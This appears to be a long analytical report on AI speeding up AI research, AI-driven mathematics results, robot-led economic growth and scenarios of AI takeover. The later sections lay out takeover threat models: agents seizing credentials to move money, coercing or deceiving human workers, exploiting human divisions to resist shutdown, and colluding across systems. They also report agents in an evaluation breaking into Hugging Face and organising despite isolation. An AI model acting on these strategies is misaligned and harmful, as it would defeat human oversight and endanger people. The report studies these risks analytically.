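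Specialists had expected a smaller effect. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's models implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The surprise could mean that their models were wrong, but it is also a reason to check the measurement carefully for errors.

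### What companies report about automation

Company figures on automation have risen even faster than benchmark scores. Chan and colleagues and Tom's Hardware give these for Anthropic:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code written by AI | low single digits (January 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
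| Success on the hardest, least-specified coding tasks | 26% (about November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Speed-up AI achieved in a test of making training code faster | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April 2026) |

The share of code written by AI is the least informative of these measures, because an engineer may spend only part of the day writing code, and AI can produce code that a person would not have bothered to write. Engineers at Anthropic were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but the company's *When AI builds itself* calls that number "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

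The rise from 1% to 26% in five months is more informative, because it covers work that AI finished without close guidance. It also casts doubt on the tenfold speed-up. If people would otherwise have done that 26%, and still did the other 74% at their old pace, they would finish everything only 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold gain would require AI to make the other 74% more than seven times as fast. That is possible, since AI also helps with work that people supervise closely, but it is a large gain to expect. A fourfold gain would require the rest to go only about three times as fast.

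The figures may also explain why METR thinks AI did not cause all of the acceleration. Scores began rising faster in October 2025, five months before the share of work done with only high-level supervision reached 1%. By October, AI could help people write code and analyse results, but it was doing very little research by itself.

Self-reports deserve particular suspicion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey on the use of models provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that people judge such effects badly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if the gain is fourfold, the company should be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times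 as fast without it. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful at the time.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to present impressive numbers. Tom's Hardware notes that the figures were unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the use of agents, researchers' time, code, experiments and benchmark scores. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents worked without human help to complete 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running a finished model). An average across such different kinds of work can hide a bottleneck that still limits the overall speed of research.

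### Benchmarks and ordinary work

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon. METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done, and measures each task's length by how long it took people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. In METR's original 2025 study, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and more recently it has doubled about every four months.

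On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on public models. According to the rest of the title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A test cannot distinguish between models that pass nearly all of it, so METR added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones.

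Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are close to a senior AI researcher's daily work, and AECI may largely fail to measure them.

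Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used AI companies' own records to compare how AI performs on benchmarks and in ordinary work. Extending METR's trend with scores from the Epoch index gives the best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, meaning they could complete tasks that take a person that long with 80% reliability. Naam estimates a time horizon of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI, which is 133 times shorter, and about 9 minutes for Google, which is 177 times shorter.

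Part of the difference arises because the companies' agents were not always running the world's best model. When Naam compares the same models, the gap shrinks but is still 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Another part may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. The high reliability standard also matters, because OpenAI's agents could finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks but reached 80% only on tasks of a few minutes.

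Naam's figures don't refute the 1.9, because they describe how much an agent can do alone, whereas METR measured how fast models were improving. A researcher can gain a great deal from an agent that fails half the time if the failures are easy to spot. But OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmark trend. If the same is true at Anthropic, a doubling on benchmarks would overstate the improvement in real work. Naam could not test this because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

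### Slower revenue growth

Revenue is a rough check on whether customers find new models more useful, and in spring 2026 it seemed to support the idea of an acceleration. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. Much of the rise came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year and becoming a larger share of the total.

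OpenAI's revenue growth has since slowed. In December 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, citing The Wall Street Journal, put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, barely changed in two months. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". Two months at one company are not much evidence, and competition can hold down revenue while models improve. Companies also use their best systems internally before they sell them. The slowdown weakens the argument from revenue more than it weakens METR's argument.

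### The claim that nothing has happened

In late November 2025, El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the idea of an intelligence explosion still had no empirical support after sixty years. According to the paper, no system had shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement. Experiments designed to produce it had levelled off after one or two cycles, and people had conceived every major advance in AI design. Performance had risen smoothly as companies added computing power, with no change in the trend.

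El Louadi also thought that improvements should become cheaper if AI was helping to make them, but found the opposite. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This is a poor test of the idea, because scores can't exceed 100% and the best models were already getting close.

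El Louadi's data ended in the third quarter of 2025, just before the acceleration at Anthropic, which METR dates from October. The new data also go against El Louadi's claim that AI improves only as fast as people pay for more computing, because training compute did not grow faster when progress sped up.

El Louadi is still right that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, but there is now some evidence for the first step towards one, AI speeding up AI research. The evidence from Anthropic covers one year, in which people still directed the most important work. The speed-up could be the start of a loop that keeps accelerating, or a single large gain from giving researchers much better tools. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details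 behind this finding.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics shows how quickly AI can overtake people once it becomes good enough at a field. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had expected the number of pairs to grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026).

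By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was that if a rule uses polynomials to move every point in space to a new position, and passes a certain test everywhere, then another set of polynomials can always undo it. Mathematicians had tried to prove this for decades.

The Navier–Stokes proof also came in 2026, as did an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann proof came in November, about six months after the Erdős result. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 for their difficulty and importance. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven before 2026.

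AI had not solved P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture or the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture by late November, when a Yam News report on the Millennium problems described all three as still open. People's ideas also remain useful. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine explained in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026).

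Many researchers' work has already changed, though. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution to a decades-old problem in theoretical computer science, a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They credited the main ideas entirely to AI and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who discussed the paper in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), says that using AI this way has become standard.

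For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (October 2026) surveyed 268 mathematics graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, which would inflate this figure. But almost all the answers came in before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the mood may have worsened since.

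Mathematics is an unusually easy field for AI to overtake humans in, because people can check an answer without knowing how it was found. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute-force search. Checking it only requires confirming that the polynomials meet the conjecture's condition and that they send two different points to the same place, so the mapping can't be reversed. A long proof takes more effort to check, but it contains everything a reader needs to judge it.

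Because attempts can be checked quickly, developers can also train a model on its own successful attempts. A failed attempt uses only computing time, and trying again requires no laboratory or permission. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI automates, partly because this research, too, is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success.

Some parts of AI research fit this description well. Anyone can time a piece of training code to see whether it runs faster, and Anthropic reported the 52-fold gain on this kind of task. But a clear measure doesn't guarantee success. OpenAI's agents failed most of the complex tasks that involved writing inference code, even though programmers can also test whether such code is correct and fast.

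Choosing a research direction is more like designing a useful test for METR, a task at which none of the models succeeded. Someone has to decide what is worth doing before anyone can score the result. Business strategy and government have the same difficulty, and their feedback takes much longer. An AI could try a thousand proofs in an afternoon, but a government that reforms its schools has to wait years for the pupils to grow up, and people may still disagree about whether the reform worked.

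## From software to factories, robots and economic growth

Proving a theorem takes little equipment beyond a computer, but producing food, electricity, weapons and chips takes machines, materials and people. Software could therefore surpass every mathematician and still have little power outside its servers. It could also fail at ordinary office work. In November 2026, Patel said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace a video editor.

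Some people expect part of this gap to last. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, predicts an intelligence explosion that greatly speeds up science, but argues that forecasts of explosive economic growth are too high by orders of magnitude.

### The physical loop

Digital minds need computers to run on, and a footnote to *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes how they could make more computers. Digital workers would design the chips and direct robots that mine the metal, build the power plants and run the chip factories. The new chips would run more digital workers, who could direct more robots.

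Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that growth through this loop depends on automating construction, machining and assembly, not on replacing doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

AI could start to transform the physical world before the robots are ready. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss three phases. At first, AI directs human workers. Later, robots build more robots and the factories that make them. In the last phase, machines assemble products atom by atom, which nobody yet knows how to do on an industrial scale.

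### Why output grows faster when labour can be manufactured

Suppose a factory has 100 machines and 100 workers, and each worker with a machine makes $100,000 worth of goods a year after the cost of materials and repairs. If the owner buys another machine for $150,000 but can't find another worker, the new machine stands idle, and output stays at $10 million a year however many more machines the owner buys.

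Now suppose robots do the work, and each costs $50,000. A robot and a machine together cost $200,000, so a year's output pays for:

$10 million ÷ $200,000 = 50 new pairs

Output rises to $15 million, which pays for 75 more pairs the next year. The factory grows by 50% a year, doubling about every 20 months, without any new inventions. A whole economy could grow the same way if it made its own machines and robots.

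In *The Duplicator*, a 2021 post, Karnofsky imagines a machine that instantly copies people and uses it to explain a common account of economic history. For thousands of years, better ideas produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. Since then, extra output has mostly made people richer instead of more numerous, and growth has been roughly steady. Copying people would restore the loop, and the new ideas would make growth accelerate.

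Karnofsky gives an example in which 100 people produce 100 units of resources a year. Every 10 units pay for one more copy, and 100 people have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5% a year. If the flow of ideas grows in proportion to the population, output develops as follows:

| Year | New ideas, no copying | Copying, no new ideas | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 122 | 146 | 189 |
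| 10 | 155 | 236 | 607 |
| 15 | 198 | 380 | 6,429 |

With both, output more than doubles in the following year, and Karnofsky's spreadsheet soon reached numbers too large for the program to handle. The example leaves out the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, which β represents in the research model. Karnofsky acknowledges this, and acknowledges that matter and energy would eventually limit growth.

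### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson reached a similar forecast from historical data. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three long periods of roughly steady growth. In the version he preferred, output doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry once that period is fully established. Farming was therefore about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry 144 times as fast as farming. If another jump of similar size followed, the new doubling time would be:

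6.3 years ÷ 246 ≈ 9 days

6.3 years ÷ 144 ≈ 16 days

The prediction that an economy of emulated minds would double every few weeks extrapolates from this pattern, but two jumps are a weak basis for a forecast. The 6.3-year doubling time is also much shorter than any the world economy has yet achieved. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson used a current doubling time of 15 years and predicted that the next one would be between a week and a month. But by his figures in that article, past jumps shortened the doubling time by a factor of 60 to 250, which would make the next one three weeks to three months.

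If the industrial period had lasted for as many doublings of the economy as hunting or farming, the next jump in growth would have come in 1976 or 1996, but it did not come in either year. The early data are also very poor. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built an elaborate model of long-run growth conceded that, because of this, the mathematics might offer no more insight than an informal argument.

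Hanson's explanation of what could cause another jump is more persuasive than the curve. Farming, mining, energy and transport are each only a few percent of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one would barely change total output. Wages make up about two-thirds of all income, so a machine that could do most human work would affect almost the whole economy at once.

### How quickly a robot economy could double

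Binder estimates the speed from US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with the buildings and equipment each one uses. The aluminium industry, for example, needs electricity, ore and machinery, and the machinery industry needs metal. Binder replaces the human workers in these tables with robots and chips, then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could produce more of itself.

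With the production methods of 2017 and no new technology, the answer is a doubling about once a year. Binder's article and the more technical *The AI industrial explosion part 1* also give results for less favourable assumptions:

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Nearly all output goes into growth | about 1 year |
| People consume half of the output | 20 months |
| Solar or nuclear power replaces fossil fuels | closer to 2 years than 1 |
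| Robots and computing cost ten times as much, and factories keep today's hours | just over 2 years |

Mining slows growth only slightly, because it accounts for about 1% of output. Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times as large as today's would use up most of the remaining oil. Construction time matters more. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished one in Shanghai in 168 days.

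These speeds apply to an economy that already consists mostly of machinery, metal and construction. Today's economy mainly produces consumer goods and services, and has few autonomous robots. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then two more to double again. Prices of physical goods rise at first as investors compete for equipment, and more people may work in factories than before.

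Chips could delay this. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* argued that advanced chips are so complex to make, and the equipment takes so long to deliver, that money alone might not double production every year. The reply was that chips are a small share of the physical capital the economy needs, so a long wait for new factories would matter little if enough of them were under construction. According to the same reply, though, the tables might hide a chip shortage inside a larger industry. This is a serious gap, because the digital workers themselves can't run without chips.

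Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for even faster growth, with doubling every week in the later phases. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an earlier analysis by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, treated the reproduction of living things as a limit on how fast machines could copy themselves. A reader objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design. The objection is fair, but machines would also need chip factories to copy themselves, which bacteria and insects do not, and a doubling time of weeks requires technology that doesn't exist.

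Binder's figure is more useful because it depends only on known methods. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The tables cannot show whether anyone will build machines that can do all the necessary work, or whether governments will allow them to operate.

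### The hardest remaining tasks

Most economists predict far less. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) collects their estimates. In one, by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, AI raises productivity by 18% over ten years and also adds one percentage point to annual growth. Another, which predicts a 15% gain over about a decade, leaves out robots and outdoor work.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) explain why growth might stay slow even as AI improves. They treat the economy as a set of tasks that all have to be done, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so that doing more of one task can't fully make up for doing too little of another. Even when machines are fast, the slowest human work limits output. In their simulation, automation makes output only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher by 2060, though growth eventually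 reaches at least 5% a year.

Binder replies that people whose jobs disappear can move to the tasks that remain. If humans still had to do one task in 20, the economy could grow about 20-fold before running short of workers, and by then engineers would probably have automated the rest. This assumes that a former accountant can learn a remaining task such as repairing a chip-making machine. A shortage of a few thousand specialists could hold up growth for years while millions of others looked for work.

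The disagreement depends more on when machines take over most tasks than on when they take over the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti also simulated a future in which machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite, and its first 75 years looked much like those in their other simulations. They based the pace of automation on the past, using ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks machines did in each period, and they call this the weakest part of their results. If AI learned most jobs within a decade, their figures would no longer apply. Binder argues that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen.

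The historical evidence so far favours the economists. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy notes that earlier transformative technologies arrived without explosive growth. But those technologies left people plenty of work that machines could not do, and AI would change that. Anton Korinek makes this point in *The economics of transformative AI*, observing that since the Industrial Revolution, factories have multiplied much faster than the workers to staff them.

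### Waiting for experiments

Physical tests can hold up even a correct idea. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012. Luuk, whose objection to a fast takeoff rests on such delays, also calculates how much a more intelligent researcher gains by choosing better ideas to test:

chance that the next test succeeds = β + (1 − β) × r

Here β is how often the researcher picks the best idea available, and r is the share of all ideas that would work. (This β is unrelated to the one in the growth model.) If 1% of ideas would work, a researcher with a β of 0.9 succeeds 90.1% of the time and one with a β of 0.1 succeeds 10.9% of the time. The better researcher is about 8 times as fast, and would be at most 9 times as fast however hard the problem was.

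But this limit depends on how good human researchers already are. If they picked the best idea only 1% of the time, the same superior researcher would be about 45 times as fast. Luuk's simulated researchers also test one idea after another, whereas a company with a thousand robotic laboratories could run many tests at once. Even then, it would be hard to find out in a week whether a material can survive ten years outdoors.

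The delay matters much more for new technology than for making more of what already exists. Binder's yearly doubling needs no discoveries beyond the AI and robots, because engineers already know how to build power plants and steelworks. Luuk's argument is strongest against forecasts that depend on atom-by-atom manufacturing within weeks.

### Permits, supply chains and rivalry

Governments can also slow fast workers by requiring approvals. When Luuk added compulsory approvals to the simulated digital research, the most capable agents' lead over ordinary ones fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. A fixed delay slows an agent proportionally more if it wastes no time on bad ideas. Real factories need planning permission, connections to the power grid and parts from suppliers with their own queues, which are among the bottlenecks that Caplan raised against Hanson.

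Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth but doubts it could stop growth altogether. If one American state banned the robots, a neighbouring state could take the factories and the profits. If the United States held back and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. A country wouldn't need to commit much of its economy, either. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* gives a simplified calculation in which investing 13% of GDP in a self-expanding robot industry doubles total output in about five years, and investing only 0.1% doubles it in about twelve.

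Rivalry will probably lead somebody to try to turn digital workers into rapid industrial growth. It is less clear that anybody could do it alone, since advanced chips currently depend on specialised suppliers in several countries. A few governments that control those suppliers could delay a rival for years, at least until the rival's digital workers learned to do the suppliers' work.

### AI as a normal technology

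The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity and computers did. They treat the invention of a method, its use in products and its spread through society as separate processes. They write that "the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" limits how fast a technology spreads (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025).

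Narayanan's examples include self-driving cars and factory electrification. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged whole buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks likewise thinks that a technology takes roughly a human lifetime to reshape the world economy.

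Narayanan and Kapoor apply this even to AI that improves itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so companies and governments have many chances to intervene. Evidence that tests exaggerate AI's usefulness supports their view. As *Lab vs. Life* explains, easily scored tasks tend to be the least like professional work, and companies' records show their agents managing much shorter tasks at work than on benchmarks.

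Much of the delay in past cases came from people learning to use a new tool. Binder replies that an AI able to do a whole job would be more like a newly arrived skilled worker, who can read the manual and ask colleagues for help. Businesses and consumers have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that a gradual start doesn't prove a technology is like earlier ones.

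Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about hospitals, courts and schools, where law and custom decide who may do the work. Their argument is weaker for a company that builds a new factory around robots, because it has no old layout to rearrange and no staff to retrain. It is even weaker for armed forces that fear falling behind. Their claim that risks begin with deployment also needs qualifying, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation, and nobody had released them as a product for that purpose.

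### Robots in late 2026

Engineers solved much of the mechanical problem long ago. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them. Binder concludes that good control is the missing part, and that an AI able to do every remote job would provide it, because some of those jobs require spatial reasoning and quick reactions.

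Robot control has improved. Developers train models to imitate recordings of people operating robots remotely, and the resulting systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models can plan a robot's actions, fly drones and program robot dogs. However, mistakes are harder to recover from in chip manufacturing than in folding laundry, because dropping a tray of half-finished chips destroys weeks of work. Practising physical tasks is also slower than practising mathematics, because each attempt takes real time and may break something.

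Humanoid robot prices are falling from a high level. Full-size models cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars in spring 2026, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, and manufacturers still made them in small numbers. Binder puts the price of Unitree's child-sized model at about $13,500 and reports that Tesla hopes to sell Optimus, a full-size robot, for $20,000. PrismaX's *A year of robotics in 10 minutes* claims that hardware supply is no longer a problem for the field. As a robotics company, PrismaX has an incentive to be optimistic, and its examples are mostly arms and walking robots for developers, not equipment that could run a mine.

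If a capable robot cost $30,000 and replaced labour worth $30 an hour around the clock, it would pay for itself quickly:

$30,000 ÷ ($30 × 24 hours × 7 days) ≈ 6 weeks

This calculation leaves out the costs of electricity, repairs and computing. Even if these made the payback period ten times as long, the robot would pay for itself in little more than a year, and few industrial investments do as well. Once robots are reliable enough, cost is unlikely to limit their use.

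### How much of the loop a takeover needs

Digital minds wouldn't need robots to gain control of an economy that humans already run. They could pay or persuade people to build and repair things, or give orders through a company or government that had put them in charge. Luuk describes cases in which a dangerous system already exists and only a weak authorisation step protects it. An agent that obtained the right password could move money or reconfigure a large computing network within seconds, without inventing anything or having physical access to a machine.

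Such agents would still depend on human workers. Chips fail, cooling systems leak, and power stations need fuel and maintenance, so a takeover that drove those workers away could end with the servers shutting down. The attackers would have to keep enough people cooperating, by payment, threats or deception, until robots could replace them. A takeover by consent avoids this problem, because the workers keep doing their jobs and may not notice that anything has changed.

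The full loop matters most when digital minds, or the people who direct them, have to defeat an opponent with its own factories. If two countries have equal industrial output and one starts doubling its output every year two years before the other does, it will be producing four times as much by the time the other starts. Binder notes that the leading country's weapons factories would need no human workers, and its armed forces would need fewer and fewer soldiers.

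## Taking control against human wishes

Generals and company directors have power because other people follow their instructions. Digital minds that wanted to take control without permission would have to frighten or deceive those people, or do without them. Writers who take this possibility seriously imagine quite different attackers, so an obstacle that would stop one might barely slow another.

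### Three accounts of a takeover

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a takeover by a single AI system far ahead of all others. He supposes that it has "cognitive superpowers", abilities vastly beyond any human's in planning, persuasion, hacking, technological research, making money and improving AI. The ability to improve AI matters most, because a system that has it can redesign itself to gain the others. The system would prepare in secret and reveal its aims only when nobody could stop it. Karnofsky, summarising the idea on Cold Takes, writes that it would also plan well enough to avoid any attempt that humans might detect and prevent.

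A leader with a decisive strategic advantage may choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for 49 months from 1945, and it did not try to rule the world. Bostrom discusses this case and gives several reasons why human leaders hold back. They may doubt that they would win, be unwilling to accept the losses, or depend on subordinates who might refuse. He thought an AI would probably have fewer such reasons. But it could still doubt that it would win, and it would probably not get another chance if it failed.

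Karnofsky's attackers are a huge population of human-level systems with no such lead, and most of them behave well most of the time. A few cause trouble, but companies keep installing more because the systems are profitable. The rest wait until enough others are ready to act, as people who hate their government often do. Because humans can switch off data centres, the systems need somewhere to run that humans can't or won't shut down. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could own such a site legally, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognise the danger. If the site could also retaliate, governments might leave it alone, as they do many small countries.

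Christiano described another kind of attacker in November 2026, in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and in an interview. In 2014 he had argued that one project could pull far ahead only through a rapid and unexpected jump in ability. He now thinks such a jump could happen soon, because companies are handing AI research over to AI. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that if this produces superintelligence quickly, people will quite likely lose control of the systems along the way.

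Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that such a system could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals". It would therefore not have to fight everybody at once. If a government tried to shut AI down, the system could spread confusion about what was happening. Ordinary people would not know whether AI had caused the problem or a government or technology company was abusing AI.

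Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, except for its timing, this is close to what Christiano might have said in 2016. Christiano used to present it more apologetically. He opened a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, by warning that it would be "a little bit on the crazier end".

| | Bostrom | Karnofsky | Christiano |
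|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One superintelligent system | A vast population of human-level systems | Superintelligent systems that came out of automated research |
| Main strength | Technology that nobody else has | Numbers and resources | Ability to exploit human disagreements |
| What it needs most | A wide lead | Cooperation between AI systems | Slow or divided governments |

### How much a short lead is worth

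In May 2026, the best open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The value of a four-month lead depends on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose that a rival has the same number of chips and follows exactly the same path four months later. The growth model used earlier for self-improving AI, in which the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, then gives these results:

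| Progress after full automation | Leader's advantage at the start | Leader's advantage after nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates (λ − β = 0.39) | 1.9 times | about 23 times |
| Stays steady (λ − β = 0) | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| Slows down (λ − β = −0.2) | 1.9 times | 1.2 times |

Without an intelligence explosion, a four-month lead is modest. With one, the leader could run about 23 times as many AI workers as a rival with the same number of chips. Rivals could match this very large advantage by pooling 23 times as many chips, and each would reach the leader's present level four months later.

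The leader would therefore have only a few months to make its advantage last. That is too little time to build most factories, so digital work offers better prospects. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of a field where a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They add that rivals who expected this might threaten or attack the leader first.

The four-month figure probably understates the true lead, because companies use stronger models internally than they release, but theft could shrink that lead. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that, according to Christiano, "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. Christiano thinks fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve.

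Theft of training methods makes Bostrom's single leader less likely, but Christiano worries that it would also make it harder for developers to stop. A company that found its systems slipping out of control would want to stop, but would feel it had to continue if a foreign rival had stolen the same methods and was still going. Rivals of equal strength can therefore prevent any one of them from dominating and still push each other into building systems that none of them can control. For this reason, Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft.

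### Would AI systems side with each other?

If many companies and governments have powerful AI, the systems might keep each other in check. Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that this protects humans only while the systems are on different sides. If AI systems collectively want something humans don't, and are willing to work together, what matters is their total strength compared with that of humans.

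Systems with different goals would have one interest in common if human control stood in the way of them all. They would also have reasons to distrust each other. Whichever system came out strongest might turn on its partners, and humans could reward any system that exposed the plan. Suppose that ten systems know about the plan, and that each independently has a 10% chance of telling humans. The chance that at least one does is:

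1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If all ten were copies that reasoned alike, either all or none would tell, and the chance that any of them told would be only 10%. The 10% is invented, but the difference between the two results is a good reason to guard AI systems with different AI systems. It is hard to know how different they are, since companies train their models on much the same text with similar methods.

The best evidence of cooperation comes from agents belonging to a single company. In the break-in at Hugging Face, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that such groups debated, pressured members, chose leaders and sacrificed themselves for the others. These writers campaign against building superintelligence and have chosen the most striking details,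 but agents clearly can organise themselves without instructions. Nobody has shown that systems from rival companies would organise together against their owners. In the simulations by Paliskara and colleagues, agents with different users mostly got in each other's way.

### Defenders with AI of their own

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with two endings. In the darker one, an AI system called Consensus-1 comes to control the world, spends months building factories, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the attacker's technology advances enormously while everybody else's barely changes, even though the scenario expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest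 AI can cover prairies with factories, the second-strongest can install air filters and sensors in buildings.

He estimates how much such measures could slow an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission to a quarter, telling infected people at once to stay at home might cut it to a third of that, and a modest boost to people's immune systems might reduce it by a further factor of 1.5:

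4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, typically infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Dividing that number by 18 brings it to one or fewer, so outbreaks would stop growing. An engineered disease could spread more easily than measles, but Buterin argues that even an imperfect defence could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has much to lose, because its attack would have a good chance of partly failing.

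This defence would work only if different authorities, human or AI, controlled security in different places, so that one system couldn't command all of it. The attacker would also have to be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, or to persuade people that defending themselves is unnecessary or criminal. Buterin thinks defenders will eventually win at computer security, because developers can use AI to find the flaws in their software before they release it. He admits that most experts are less optimistic. He suggests countering persuasion by giving everyone an AI adviser loyal to them, starting with politicians and officials.

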